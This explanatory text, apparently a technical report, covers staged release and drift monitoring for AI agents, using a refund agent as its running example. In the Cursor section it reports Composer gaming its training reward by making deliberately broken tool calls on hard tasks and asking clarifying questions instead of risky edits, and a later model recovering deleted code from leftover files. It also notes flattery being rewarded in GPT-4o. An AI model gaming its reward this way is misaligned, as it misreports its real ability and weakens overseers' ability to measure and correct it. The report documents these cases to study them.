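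| Old version in shadow: it receives every message but its replies go nowhere | A comparison on identical messages, and a version that is already running if the company needs to roll back | Shared drift, and how customers would respond to the old version |
| Repeated replay: both versions process last week's records | The error rates of both versions on recent requests, without exposing customers to the old one | Customers' reactions, and any error that the grader's own rules overlook |

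Holdback groups are common in online experiments. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) points out that a permanent change keeps affecting users after a short experiment ends, so holdbacks are useful when effects build up slowly. But Xu and colleagues observed that many teams run these groups for a long time and then end them without learning anything. They recommend a holdback only when a team has a specific question, for example about a feature that users take months to discover.

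Detecting a difference with a small holdback group also takes a long time. With 1,000 conversations a day, the company would need about five months to detect a gap of 0.05 points, even if it knew the new version's error rate exactly. The two groups may also influence each other. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) describes features that work between pairs of users, where holding back one user keeps both on the old experience. At the refund company, a fraudster who learns a trick from the new version can try it on the old one.

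Replay is more informative if the company also keeps a fixed set of old records. Each week, the company runs the live version on the fixed set and on fresh records, restoring the files and rules that applied to each. If errors rise only on the fresh records, the customers or the right answers have probably changed. If errors rise on both, the cause is probably part of the system, such as the serving software, a tool or the grader.

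A company that rents its model from a provider may not know when the provider changes it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap check in which the customer repeatedly sends the same prompts and compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training. The check works only with services that return these probabilities, and it does not show whether the changed model is better or worse.

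### How drift detectors work

A drift detector is a program that raises an alarm when recent data differ too much from earlier data. Some detectors compare inputs, which requires no labels. A common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. Developers sort the inputs into groups and compare each group's current share, pᵢ, with its share in a reference period, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

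The index is zero when the shares are identical, and many companies set the alarm at 0.2. If gift cards grow from 5% to 10% of conversations, the index is only about 0.04, which is too low to trigger the alarm, although the agent now handles 5,000 more gift-card conversations a day. The index also misses concept drift, because it stays at zero when only the right answers change.

PSI can also raise alarms when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data without drift. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. This happens because small samples differ by chance. With ten groups, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n for a sample of n records, which is 0.18 when n is 50. The refund company has plenty of conversations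 overall, but it would have this problem if it monitored a small subset, such as customers writing in a rare language.

Other detectors track errors. The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, keeps a running error rate p over all t decisions checked so far, with standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/t). It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. According to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017), the method gives a warning when

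p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min

and declares drift when the multiplier reaches 3. At the warning level, the system starts building a replacement model but keeps using the old one, as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains.

Suppose reviewers have checked 20,000 of the refund agent's decisions and found a steady error rate p of 0.50%. The standard deviation s is about 0.05 points, so DDM gives a warning when p + s reaches 0.60% and declares drift at 0.65%. If the true rate jumps to 1.50%, the warning comes after about 1,000 more checked decisions and the drift alarm after about 2,200. Because p is an average over the whole history, a long stable period delays detection.

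Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, avoids this by discarding old data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a window of recent results whose length depends on how much the data are changing. ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. It drops the older part if the two error rates differ by more than

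√[(2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)] + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′),

where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and σ² is the variance of the results in the window. δ′ is the permitted false alarm rate divided by the window's length, to allow for the many splits. While the environment is stable the window grows and the estimate becomes more precise. After a change, the window shrinks to the new period.

The table shows how many checked decisions each method needs to detect a jump from 0.50% to 1.50%, assuming errors arrive exactly at their average rates and ADWIN's permitted false alarm rate is 5%.

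| Decisions checked before the jump | Further decisions needed by DDM | Further decisions needed by ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,200 | 4,100 |
| 200,000 | 6,500 | 3,500 |

If reviewers check 1,000 decisions a day, detection takes between two days and a week, with 1,000 extra wrong refunds each day. A slow rise is harder to detect with either method. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes sudden drift from gradual drift, in which old and new patterns mix for a while, and from recurrent drift, such as the yearly return of Christmas shoppers.

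### How reliable the alarms are

A detector of this second kind uses only a particular model's mistakes, so its results depend on that model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM on the same data stream with several models. It raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 cases with a simple statistical classifier, but about once every 1,400 with a decision tree. The refund company should therefore tune its detector on its own agent's records and check the settings again after each release. Across 16 datasets, Iovine and colleagues also found that detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift.

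They count further alarms within a set period after a correct detection as repeats, not as new false alarms. The company could adopt the same rule to avoid opening a separate investigation for each repeat alarm.

False alarms add up across signals, as they do across guardrail metrics. If the company checks 20 independent signals every day, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm will occur on about 18% of days, or five or six days a month. If real changes occur once every 90 days, only about one alarm day in 17 is caused by a real change, even if the detectors never miss one. Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes.

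In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) found that DDM, at its default settings, raised an alarm in 80% of test runs without drift, while ADWIN missed 60% of the changes in one kind of stream. Oda was proposing a rival detector, and the comparison used ten runs per kind of stream, so these rates are rough. They are still a reason to test a detector on a long stretch of ordinary records before relying on it.

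### Late and missing labels

Late labels delay every alarm that depends on errors. In Oda's test, detection took 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. If the refund company relied on disputes, which customers can file for 60 days, an alarm that should take three days could take two months.

A label can also arrive after the conditions it describes have gone. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the drift takes. At a ratio of 0.25, the labels still describe current conditions, but at 2 they describe conditions that no longer exist. If a fraud scheme lasts 30 days and its labels take 60 days to arrive, a model retrained on those labels learns to resist a scheme that has already ended.

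Some labels never arrive, and the agent's own decisions can affect which ones are missing. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that the measured error rate is then biased as well as late. Suppose the company eventually discovers every wrong payment, but only 20% of wrongly refused customers complain. If the agent makes 500 mistakes of each kind a day, the company counts 600. The agent then becomes stricter and makes 300 wrong payments and 1,200 wrong refusals a day. The company counts 540 and sees an improvement, although the true total has risen from 1,000 to 1,500. To avoid this bias, reviewers must check a random sample that includes refusals nobody disputed.

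A language model can label far more conversations than people can. Suppose it finds errors in 0.70% of 100,000 conversations. People check a random 5,000 of these conversations and find 50 errors where the model found 35. The model therefore undercounts by 0.30 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 1.00%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) similarly combines a few human labels with many from a model. In tests on question answering, this greatly reduced the average time to an alarm, and more accurate labelling models helped more. The human sample has to be recent, because a change in return policy can make the labelling model wrong too.

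Another approach estimates accuracy from the live model's confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that these estimates are usually too high after concept drift. An agent that still applies the 60-day limit will be just as confident when it pays a late claim.

### Telling drift from corrupted data

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One week, recorded listening falls. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the step that matches users to their listening records may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The model's inputs look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining the model and the second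 for repairing the matching step.

The team simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed leavers and false alarms. One method assumes that the population has changed, so it gives more weight to past users who resemble the current ones. Its estimate was off by 0.01 when listening had fallen and by 0.16 when the matching step had failed. A second method, which assumes a recording fault, was off by 0.05 when matching had failed and by 0.41 when listening had fallen. Assuming that performance had not changed gave errors of 0.12 when listening had fallen and 0.09 when matching had failed, so adjusting for the wrong cause was worse than not adjusting.

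Their remedy is to monitor the data pipeline itself, for example by recording which matches fail and how old each table is. Engineers can then reproduce the observed fault in old records with known outcomes and measure the damage. Suppose the refund agent's courier data list 8% of parcels as undelivered, instead of the usual 2%. The company can ask the courier about 50 of those parcels. If most arrived, the company can blank or falsify the same field in last month's records and replay them to estimate how many wrong refunds the fault is causing.

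Drift has more possible sources in language-model agents. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it can arise in the prompts, model, retrieval system, tools, user feedback, or refusal policy. A dated log of changes to each gives investigators a place to start.

### Three faults in serving Claude

In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how a fault can be almost unnoticeable when it is deployed and become serious after an unrelated change.

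From 5 August, the first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, that unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misrouted. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted.

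The second bug, from 25 August, sometimes caused Claude to produce characters that did not belong, such as Thai script in an English answer. The third appeared when a rewrite of the code that selects each token removed a workaround that had been hiding a compiler fault. As a result, the code sometimes failed to consider the most probable token. The fault depended on batch size and even on whether debugging tools were on.

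Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests and releases changes to small canary groups first. Its tests missed the problem users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The three bugs also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

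At the start, the routing fault would have been hard to detect with a canary. Suppose a misrouted request fails 10% of the time and a normal one 5%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises by 0.04 percentage points, and detecting this takes about 4.7 million requests in each group. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises by 0.8 points, and about 12,500 requests in each group are enough. The share of misrouted requests grew twentyfold without any new version of the model, so a canary that compared only model versions would have had no new version to test on 29 August.

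Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive tests and would run quality tests continuously on its real production systems. To catch the routing bug, test prompts would have to pass through the same load balancer as customers' requests. At the peak, about 16 of every 100 test prompts would have reached the wrong servers. If engineers recorded which server answered each prompt, they could compare correctly routed and misrouted prompts directly instead of looking for a small change in the average. The tests would still need to resemble real use. Short single prompts, for example, would have missed the Claude Code bug that arose only in idle sessions.

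Monitoring can detect changes in what users ask for without exposing their messages. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system, used in a service with hundreds of millions of users, that works from structured descriptions of requests instead of their text. Engineers would still need the text of the answers to find errors such as a stray Thai word.

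### Retrain, alert or roll back

Sadeghian and colleagues studied what a system should do after an alarm. Their policy, Retrain-Alert-Rollback, moves between five states: normal service, two canary stages and two kinds of hold.

When a detector signals drift, the system retrains only if at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts staff and continues with the current model. A retrained model first handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. It then handles all cases, while the old model runs in shadow, until 600 have labels. The system rolls back if the new model falls too far behind the old one, does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or receives corrupted inputs.

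After a rollback for poor quality, the system briefly pauses retraining, unless accuracy falls severely. After a rollback for corrupted data, it waits to retrain until 200 consecutive cases look clean or a longer time limit expires.

The policy checks the inputs in real time for problems such as missing values or a frozen reading. Everything that needs labels, including accuracy and the comparison in the canary, runs with a delay, which is 800 cases in the main experiments. A refund agent on the same plan could react to a broken courier feed within minutes while its evidence on disputes was still weeks old.

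Label delays make the full cycle long. From the start of a change, the system needs about 2,700 cases to collect labels and 3,700 for the canary. In one stream of electricity-market data, the detector signalled changes about every 1,700 cases, so the next change would usually arrive before the system had adapted to the last one.

The team tested the policy on 13 data streams, eight of them public and five made by adding changes to real data. Each correct prediction earned one point, and each retraining lost a set number of points. When the deduction was one point, the best policy on every stream was to retrain on a fixed schedule or at every alarm. At some larger deductions, the full policy beat both of these and doing nothing on four streams. On one of the four, it did so for deductions between about 41 and 1,013 points. The full policy also retrained less often before any planted change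 had occurred. On a stream with one sudden change, it retrained 60 times before the change across 30 runs, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm.

When the penalty for retraining was one point, removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, lowered it on one and left it unchanged on the other. The canary had delayed or rejected many models that would have helped, while an outdated model kept making mistakes. Removing the canary also removed rollback, which was possible only from a canary stage.

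This is good evidence that waiting for a canary to finish can lead to more errors, especially when the old model is already failing. A company whose old model still works well loses less by waiting. The scoring also treated all errors as equal. Suppose nine out of ten retrained models would each prevent 100 errors during the canary period, and the tenth would cause 500. Skipping the canary then prevents 400 errors overall. But if the tenth model's errors are large refunds that cost five times as much as other errors, skipping the canary results in a net loss equivalent to 1,600 ordinary errors.

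The study did not test unequal error costs, so it does not show that a canary is worthwhile when errors are expensive. Adding a canary to the policy of retraining at every alarm reduced the worst fall in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams, which counts against using one. The experiments also used small models on tabular data and simulated the canary, so they cannot establish whether an agent that moves money should have one. A company running such an agent should estimate how often its new versions are harmful, how much each harmful version would cost, and how much it loses by waiting.

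### What to do when an alarm sounds

The refund company should write its response plan before release. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, recommends recording five things for each monitored condition: the assumption behind it, the signal, the threshold, the required response with its deadline, and the person responsible.

Staff should first confirm the alarm on new data. Reviewers can check 1,000 new conversations chosen at random. If the live version's rate of wrong refunds is normally 0.45%, ten or more wrong refunds would occur only about 2% of the time at that rate, but 91% of the time if the rate had risen to 1.45%. For a severe signal, such as duplicate payments, the company should restrict the agent first and confirm afterwards.

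To classify the change, staff can review the log of recent alterations, test the data feeds, and run the live version on the fixed set of old records. They should also break the errors down by slice. In Oda's experiments, the benefit of retraining depended on the cause. When only the mix of inputs had changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. When the right answers had changed, it raised accuracy by 5 points in one stream and about 26 in another.

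While the investigation continues, the company can limit the damage by lowering the cap on refunds or having staff approve the affected kind of claim. It should also pause training and new memory entries so that the agent does not learn from bad data. Staff should lift these restrictions when tests show that the problem is gone, not after a fixed time. In all 30 runs of a follow-up experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues, a system with a fixed waiting period was still locked when a real change arrived, while a system that checked for clean data had already resumed. The team designed the data stream to expose this difference, so the result shows that a fixed wait can fail, but not how often.

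Rolling back makes sense only if the old version does better on recent records. In the shared-fraud example, the old version's rate is 1.50% and the live version's is 1.45%, so a rollback would add 50 wrong refunds a day.

The old version's rules may also be out of date. Updating them creates a new candidate, which needs at least a replay and a sandbox test before it serves anyone. The company needs a third option that depends on neither version. A short program could pay claims under $50 when the courier confirms the return and the date is within the limit, and queue the rest for staff. Customers would wait longer, but the company would have time to collect labels and retrain.

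After the repair, the company should repeat every stage whose result depended on something that has changed.

| Confirmed cause | Immediate restriction | Lasting repair | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data | Staff decide claims that rely on the faulty feed | Fix the feed and remove the bad records from training data and memory | Replay of affected cases; all four if the agent has already learned from the bad data |
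| Fault in serving software or a tool | Move traffic to working servers, or restore the earlier software | Fix the fault and add a test for it | Sandbox with the fault, then shadow under full load and a short bounded rollout |
| Different mix of customers, same right answers | Staff handle any slice that exceeds its limit | Update the test sample; retrain only if errors remain too high | Replay on fresh records; all four after retraining |
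| Different right answers | The payment tool blocks refunds that the new rule forbids | Update the rules and the graders, and retrain if the agent ignores the new rule | All four, with corrected answers |
| Customers reacting to the agent | Staff approve claims that use the new trick | Retrain on examples of the trick | All four, with simulated customers who adapt and a rollout long enough for real ones to do so |

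Finally, the company should reset its detectors using data from after the repair. If the reference period includes the weeks of fraud, the detectors will treat an error rate of 1.45% as normal.

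## Choosing the stages, their order and their length

Putting every change through all four stages at full length would take the refund company months, and most changes don't need it. A friendlier greeting can do little damage, but letting the system pay larger refunds could cost the company a lot of money before the first dispute arrives.

### A decision procedure

The company can often save work by choosing a smaller change. Yan and colleagues suggest adding a memory entry when an agent keeps missing the same fact, editing the harness when it picks the wrong tool, and retraining only when a failure persists across many users, tasks and tools. They also treat doing nothing and rolling back as ordinary options.

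Next, the company estimates how much harm a bad version could do before anyone stopped it. This sets the largest safe share of live use:

largest share = acceptable loss / (conversations a day × extra error rate × cost per error × days until staff stop it).

Suppose the company is willing to risk $20,000, and a severe fault would wrongly pay 20% of customers $60 each. If staff need one day to stop it, the change can be released to at most 20,000 / (100,000 × 0.20 × 60 × 1), or about 1.7%, of the 100,000 daily conversations. If the company learned of the fault only from disputes a month later, the limit would fall to about 0.06%, or 56 conversations a day. Holding each payment until staff have checked it would prevent most of the loss, so the company could safely use a larger share.

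| What to estimate | When a short test is enough | When the company needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one error | A few wasted minutes: replay and a brief rollout | Lost money, health or private data: all four stages, with tight caps |
| Whether staff can undo it | Restoring the old version repairs everything | Staff approve each action until the evidence is strong |
| Time until outcomes are known | Hours: each live step can last days | Weeks: each live step outlasts the delay, or reviewers judge cases early |
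| Speed of change in the environment | Slow: results stay useful for months | Fast: shorter stages, with a new replay just before release |
| Rate of new versions | A few a year: people examine each one | Several a day: automatic gates for small, reversible changes and a slower path for the rest |

The last two rows can conflict with the first three. If a new version arrives every week and its rollout takes nine days, versions pile up. The company can combine several changes into one candidate, which makes faults harder to trace, or it can release less often.

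*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that learn from their own programming work, bases the timing of a change's adoption on similar factors: how uncertain the evidence is, how deep the change goes, how widely the agent will reuse it, and how hard it would be to reverse.

### The usual order

Developers usually run the cheap and harmless stages first, so that weak candidates fail before they cost much or reach a customer. Suppose replay costs $500 and rejects 30% of candidates, while shadow deployment costs $10,000 and rejects 20%, independently of replay. Running replay first costs 500 + 0.70 × 10,000 = $7,500 per candidate on average, while running shadow deployment first costs 10,000 + 0.80 × 500 = $10,400. In general, the test with the lower ratio of cost to rejection rate should go first. Counting harm to customers as well as money puts the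 bounded rollout last.

However, the sandbox is a better place to start than replay for a new ability that the old records barely test, such as offering store credit.

Replay and sandbox tests can run at the same time because neither affects customers. A shadow run can join them if the candidate has only read access to live systems. Running these stages together saves days but wastes money when replay alone would have rejected the candidate. The bounded rollout should wait for the other results.

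Developers sometimes change the candidate partway through the stages, perhaps to fix a fault found in the sandbox. Any change makes it a new candidate on the gate sheet, but the company can still decide how much of the earlier testing to repeat.

| Alteration | What expires | How to continue |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | All results | Start again with replay |
| A reworded prompt | All results about replies and decisions | Replay both wordings on the same records, repeat the sandbox and a short shadow run, and restart the live comparison |
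| A tool or its permissions | Results for every task that uses the tool | Return to the sandbox, with real writes to a copy |
| Serving software | Reply times and borderline decisions | Replay, then shadow under full load |
| A larger share of traffic, same candidate | Nothing, but the new load is untested | Continue, and compare the versions within each step |
| A gate loosened after the results came in | The pass itself | Test against the new gate with fresh data |

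### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its coding model Composer far faster than any timetable described so far would allow. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs a test suite and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions.

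The suite includes CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the next model, explains that the company updates these tasks regularly and runs them on a fixed copy of its live software. Separate tests check how the model handles vague requests, interruptions, and questions that call for an answer instead of an edit.

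Cursor also ran an A/B test of improvements to Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The results support the method as a whole but do not show that each five-hour release was better than the one before.

During this training, the model learned two ways to game its reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

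The second trick was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point and a bad one loses 1. An edit with a 40% chance of success averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points, while a question scores zero. Asking is sometimes right, but this reward never penalized asking too often, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward. A test for unwanted edits would not have caught the problem, because a model that seldom edits does well on it.

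### Speed or caution

One argument for short cycles is that nearly all the training data then come from the version that Cursor is about to update. Jackson and colleagues explain that data from older versions make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

They also argue that real users expose cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a programmer whose code doesn't work will complain. They acknowledge that this depends on the reward capturing what users want. OpenAI's users preferred the flattering GPT-4o, so their ratings rewarded flattery. Developers can also catch cheating in simulated training if they watch the model's steps. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a later model that recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. Cursor discovered this with automated monitoring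 agents.

Waiting has a cost too. If the refund candidate would prevent 100 wrong refunds a day, a two-week shadow run allows 1,400 of them.

The main argument for slower gates is that a hasty release exposes users to errors, some of which take time to appear. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security hole might go unnoticed for a week, during which a five-hour cycle could produce 33 newer versions, each trained from the last. Going back to the version before the fault would discard everything useful the later versions had learned. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, so their cycle will have to adapt.

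Fast releases suit Composer better than the refund agent. Programmers can usually inspect an edit and undo it within minutes, while a refund takes money out of the company's account and an error may surface two months later. The refund company could still update the agent's tone quickly, but it should not use customers' immediate satisfaction to train the agent to approve claims, because customers like getting refunds whether or not their claims are valid.

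### An agent with only one user

A canary needs many users, or at least many separate tasks. If a personal assistant handles 30 requests a day, a 1% canary would receive about one request every three days. The old and new versions would also need to share memory, passwords and unfinished conversations, and each could alter them while the other was working.

*MOSS*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lets an agent rewrite its own source code, including the parts of the harness that route messages and manage tools. It uses trial runs, user consent and automatic rollback in place of a canary release. They tested it on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent.

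MOSS collects parts of conversations that went badly, which it finds by scanning past sessions or through user complaints. A separate coding agent finds the cause, plans a repair and writes the code, with reviews of both the plan and the code. MOSS then starts temporary copies of the new version and has each attempt the failed tasks several times. These copies cannot reach the live agent or the user's stored memory and passwords.

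If the repair works, MOSS notifies the user, who can read the plan, the code changes and the scores. MOSS replaces the live program only after the user agrees, and it leaves the user's data in place. It then checks the new version every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If three checks in a row succeed, the change becomes permanent. Otherwise, MOSS restores the last version known to work.

These checks test whether the program runs but not whether its answers are right, so an agent that paid every refund claim would pass. The trial also repeats only the tasks that prompted the repair, and it has no equivalent of OpsHarness's outer gate to catch damage elsewhere. The user could catch such damage, but the repair in the published example was a change of 177 lines of code, and few people can judge a change that size.

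In that example, the average score on four office tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one repair. MOSS had used the same four tasks to design the repair, and the test setup approved the swap automatically instead of asking a user. The result shows that an agent can repair known faults in its own code, but it is no evidence about the agent's other work. A safer version would add an outer gate and let the user return to the old program for some weeks after the swap.

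### Provisional admission

Zhou and colleagues recommend treating every adopted change as provisional, so that developers keep monitoring it and may later revise, suspend or retire it. They also recommend closer scrutiny for changes that affect more tasks. A remembered fact about one project needs only a light check before adoption, provided the agent checks it again before each use. A new tool or harness rule can affect every task, so it needs tests on unseen tasks and a working rollback.

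Some coding products already have checks on what they learn. According to the survey, GitHub Copilot compares remembered facts with the current code and drops those it no longer uses, while Google's Gemini CLI asks for approval before it applies any memory or skill it has drafted.

A learned change needs new evidence before it is applied more widely. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that success in one setting shows a change is useful there but does not permit the agent to reuse it elsewhere. Suppose that during a courier strike the refund agent learns to accept a photograph as proof of return. This is sensible in the affected region during the strike, but as a general rule it would invite fraud. The memory entry should therefore specify a region and an expiry date, and the company should test it as a new candidate before applying it anywhere else.

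Early suspension matters because later learning can build on a mistake. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which an agent that kept every new skill improved at first and then got worse. Removing the harmful skills recovered only part of the loss, because newer skills had inherited their errors. The company should therefore record which earlier entries each new skill draws on.

### Longer tests and older evidence

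A longer test reduces the effect of chance, but more of its data describe conditions that have passed. Suppose the company averages the candidate's error rate over the last t days. Let s be the standard error after one day, and let the true rate rise by d each day. The average then lags behind the current rate by about d × t / 2, and the expected squared error is

s² / t + (d × t / 2)²,

which is smallest when t³ = 2s² / d².

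At 10% of traffic, with reviewers checking every conversation, the standard error of one day's measured rate, s, is about 0.07 percentage points. If the true rate rises by 0.01 points a day, the best averaging period is about five days. A four-week average would have a chance error of only about 0.013 points, but it would lag behind the true rate by 0.14 points. If the rate rises a tenth as fast, the best period is about three weeks.

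This calculation applies to the candidate's own error rate. A comparison with the incumbent can run for longer, because drift that affects both versions equally cancels out. The company can use data from the whole rollout for the comparison and only data from the latest week or so for the absolute limit.

### How small changes add up

Small losses can add up over a series of updates even when each update passes every gate. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates this with a diagnostic program and calls it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. The simulation measured the share of sick patients the program flagged and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update could pass if it improved one measure and lost no more than five percentage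 points on the other.

Each simulated update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every two consecutive updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, and 20 updates would lower both by 12.5. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently ended with a much worse program.

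Comparing updates only with the first version can also let bad updates through. In another simulation, the updates improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. By then the first version was easy to beat, so this policy approved almost everything and had the worst results of all. Feng and colleagues recommend comparing each candidate with every version approved so far.

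Comparing new versions with a fixed older one also lets the company detect small losses that add up over several releases. Suppose each release raises the refund agent's wrong-refund rate by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting a single rise from 0.50% to 0.51% takes about 7.9 million conversations per version, or more than two years at 10% of traffic. After ten releases the rate is 0.60%, and detecting the difference from the original version takes about 86,000 conversations per version, or nine days. The company can make this comparison by replay, running both versions on the same fresh records under current rules, so that no customer has to use the old one.

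A gate that accepts any change with a higher score can also let worse changes through by chance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) found that 45.59% of the updates agents adopted under this rule were inferior. It attributes this to noisy scores and repeated use of the same test tasks.

Their alternative, TRUST, reduced the figure to 2.78% by spreading an error budget over all the rounds. The budget limits the expected share of adopted updates that are worse by more than a set tolerance. TRUST scores the evidence for each update much like the sequential test for wrong refunds. With a budget of 10% over 20 rounds and the default allocation, the first update must score 200. After four updates have passed, the next needs only 40, because one mistake would then be a smaller share of the adopted updates.

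Stricter rules don't have to slow progress, because an agent that keeps fewer bad edits has a better base for later ones. Agents using TRUST ended with higher average scores than those using the simple rule or rival statistical gates. The task-by-task gate in Wang and colleagues' *SAGE* cut the share of broken tasks in 19 of 20 settings and gave the highest final score in all 20.

Limiting the chance of even one bad update is much more demanding. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) does this for an endless series of edits by giving each one a smaller share of the allowed error probability than the last. The hundredth edit gets about 1/7,200 of the total. At Cursor's pace, that edit would arrive within three weeks, and it would need extremely strong evidence to be accepted.

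Error budgets do not replace the fixed older version, because losses within TRUST's tolerance never count against the budget, however many there are. Like the two-gate rule, TRUST assumes that the tasks stay statistically the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods against bio-creep share this limitation.

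### Two timetables

The refund agent asks some customers for "proof of purchase", and the company wants it to explain that a photograph of the receipt is enough. The new wording should not change who gets a refund, staff can restore the old wording in minutes, and most customers reply within two days.

| Day | Test | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replay 20,000 recent conversations and run the sandbox overnight | Refund decisions differ hardly more than between two runs of the old wording |
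| 2 | Shadow all traffic during the four busiest hours | 95% of replies arrive within ten seconds |
| 3–9 | Give the new wording to 10% of customers | Fewer customers give up, and errors and complaints stay within their limits |
| 10–11 | Keep the same share and wait for late replies from the first week | The result holds |
| 12 | Release to everyone | The old wording stays ready for a month |

The shadow run is short because it can't show whether customers understand the agent's request for a receipt. If 20% of customers now give up when asked for one, and the agent asks 2,000 customers a day in the test group, three days of live testing are enough to detect a fall to 18%. The live test still lasts a full week so that it includes the weekend. If replay shows that the new wording affects refund decisions, the company should treat it as a change to those decisions and test it for longer.

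Suppose the second change would let the agent pay refunds of up to $2,000 by itself, while staff now approve every refund above $500. About 1,000 customers a day claim refunds between $500 and $2,000. One error can cost the company $2,000, which it may be unable to recover, and customers have 60 days to dispute a decision.

| Days | Test | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Replay 10,000 recent large claims, and run a sandbox with simulated fraudsters who learn from each round | No wrong refund above $500 and no duplicate payment |
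| 11–24 | Shadow: staff decide 14,000 large claims while the agent's decisions go unused | The same |
| 25–38 | The agent proposes payments on 100 large claims a day, and staff approve each one | The same, and no sign that customers have learned a trick |
| 39–128 | The agent alone decides 50 claims a day of up to $1,000, with a 24-hour hold on payments | No wrong payment from the first 30 days, once their dispute period has ended |
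| 129–218 | The agent alone decides 250 claims a day of up to $2,000, with the same hold | The same |
| 219 | Release to everyone | Staff keep checking a random sample |

The condition of no wrong refunds is strict. An agent that wrongly refunds one claim in 10,000 has only a 25% chance of meeting it in the shadow run. The payment tool can help by rejecting any large refund until the courier confirms the return.

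Each solo stage lasts 90 days because payments made on its thirtieth day remain open to dispute for another 60 days. By day 128, the first replay is 118 days old. At the earlier rate of one important change every 90 days, there is a 73% chance that at least one has occurred since that replay. The company should therefore repeat the replay and sandbox tests on current records before it moves to the next stage.

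Seven months is a long wait, but employees already handle these claims, so the main drawback is the staff time. The agent's new authority remains provisional after release. If the sample shows a wrong refund above $500, the payment tool lowers the agent's limit to $500 and staff take over the larger claims again.
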